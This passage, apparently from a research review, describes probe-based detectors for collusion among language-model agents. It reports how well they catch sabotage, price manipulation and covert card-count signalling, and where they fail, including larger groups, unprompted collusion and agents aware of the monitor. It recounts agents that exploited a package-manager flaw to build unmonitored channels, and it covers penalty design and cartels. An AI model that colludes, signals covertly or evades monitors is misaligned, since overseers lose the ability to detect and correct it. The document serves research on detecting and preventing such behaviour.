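Rose and colleagues tested five methods. One takes the highest individual score, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1 would give 2.0 under the first method and 1.7 under the second. If all four agents colluded and scored 1.9, the second method would give 0. A third method compares the agents' activations without using the probe.

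They then applied the detector to tasks it had not trained on. In the first set, agents colluded to sabotage software, manipulate a stock price or slant the news, among other things. In the second, one blackjack player counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The table shows the worst and best of the five methods. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

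| Model | Sabotage and manipulation | Blackjack signals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The blackjack result is impressive because reading the conversation worked so poorly. A Claude Sonnet model caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs, even after seeing examples from the detector's training data. But no method was best in every setting, so an operator who doesn't know what form the collusion will take can't be sure of picking a good one.

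A detector that scores high on this measure can also raise more false alarms than correct ones when collusion is rare. When Rose and colleagues set the alarm to go off in only 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusive runs in the first set of tasks. If one run in a hundred were collusive, 10,000 runs would produce 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

Repeated observation might help detect collusion. Suppose the same pair colluded in ten runs and each run had an independent 38% chance of raising an alarm. Requiring at least two alarms would catch the pair 94% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest pair 0.4% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that misses one kind of collusion will probably miss it again. Rose and colleagues describe statistical methods for accumulating evidence over time but leave large-scale tests to future work.

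Detection was harder in larger groups. With eight agents and two colluders, the best method scored 0.64 on the first set of tasks, compared with 0.88 for the same model with four agents. It still detected the blackjack signals almost perfectly.

The results were also much weaker when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one experiment, two agents checked each other's work, but a fault cut off their messages, so they couldn't verify it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way the researchers counted as collusive. The best of the five methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. Only 2 of the 229 cases contained any written sign of collusion. Rose and colleagues can't say whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly, and if they judged badly, there may have been no collusion for the probe to find.

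The detector also needs access to every agent's activations. A company can monitor its own agents this way, but rival sellers are unlikely to give that access to each other, or even to a regulator. Agents may also evade the monitor more easily if they know about it. Rose and colleagues cite later work by Das and colleagues in which such probes still ranked runs well when agents knew they were being monitored, but sometimes caught far fewer colluding runs at a fixed alarm threshold.

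### Limiting what an attack can reach

The surest way to prevent an attack is to remove the agent's ability to carry it out. Manheim discusses the extreme version, keeping an AI in a "box" with no contact with the outside world. This protects outsiders only as long as nothing escapes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to Rose and colleagues, they exploited a flaw in a package manager, a tool for installing software, to build unmonitored channels.

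Weaker limits suit agents that have to interact. Designers can write formal safety rules against well-understood dangers, and Manheim gives the example of rules that keep self-driving cars from hitting each other. Such rules are harder to write for a market, where harm doesn't follow from simple physics. Designers can also have agents choose at random among good actions instead of always taking the best one. This can keep an agent from exploiting others, but Manheim points out that others can still exploit it.

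In a game, the designer can make attacks weaker, stop attackers from keeping the loot, or increase the penalty for attacking. The right penalty depends on whether the agents can cooperate, because two allies taking turns can gain from attacks that would not benefit a lone attacker. A designer who tested the agents one at a time could set the penalty far too low.

Removing weapons may not be enough to prevent harm, as Garbus and Pollack's trading game showed. The designer would also have to look for harm in ordinary actions, and restricting those actions makes the environment less useful for studying anything else.

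### Keeping punishment without keeping cruelty

If designers remove every way for agents to harm each other, the agents also lose the ability to punish. An agent might need that ability to deter others from taking too much. In Perolat and colleagues' harvest game, the beam helped preserve the apples even though nobody had designed it as a punishment.

Limited penalties can be enough to deter agents. In Tang and colleagues' public goods game, four fines of just over 0.1 each outweigh the gain from not contributing, whereas a single hit from the beam in the experiments on envy took 50 points. A cap on the total fine would keep most of the deterrent while ruling out punishments of that size.

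The cap can't be too low if agents often fail to notice free-riding. If they catch it only one time in ten, the fines must be ten times as large, or just over 1 from each of the four agents. Macé and colleagues also point out that observers need a way to tell justified punishment from spite. A cap limits the damage an agent can do whatever its motive, so it helps even without a reliable test.

But a limited fine can support a cartel. If a seller would gain 0.4 by cutting its price, the same four fines would deter it, and buyers would not get the lower price. A designer could reasonably keep the fines in a public goods game without outsiders, but in a market it would be safer to remove them and let sellers respond only through their own prices. The experiments with Q-learning sellers show that even this may not keep prices competitive.
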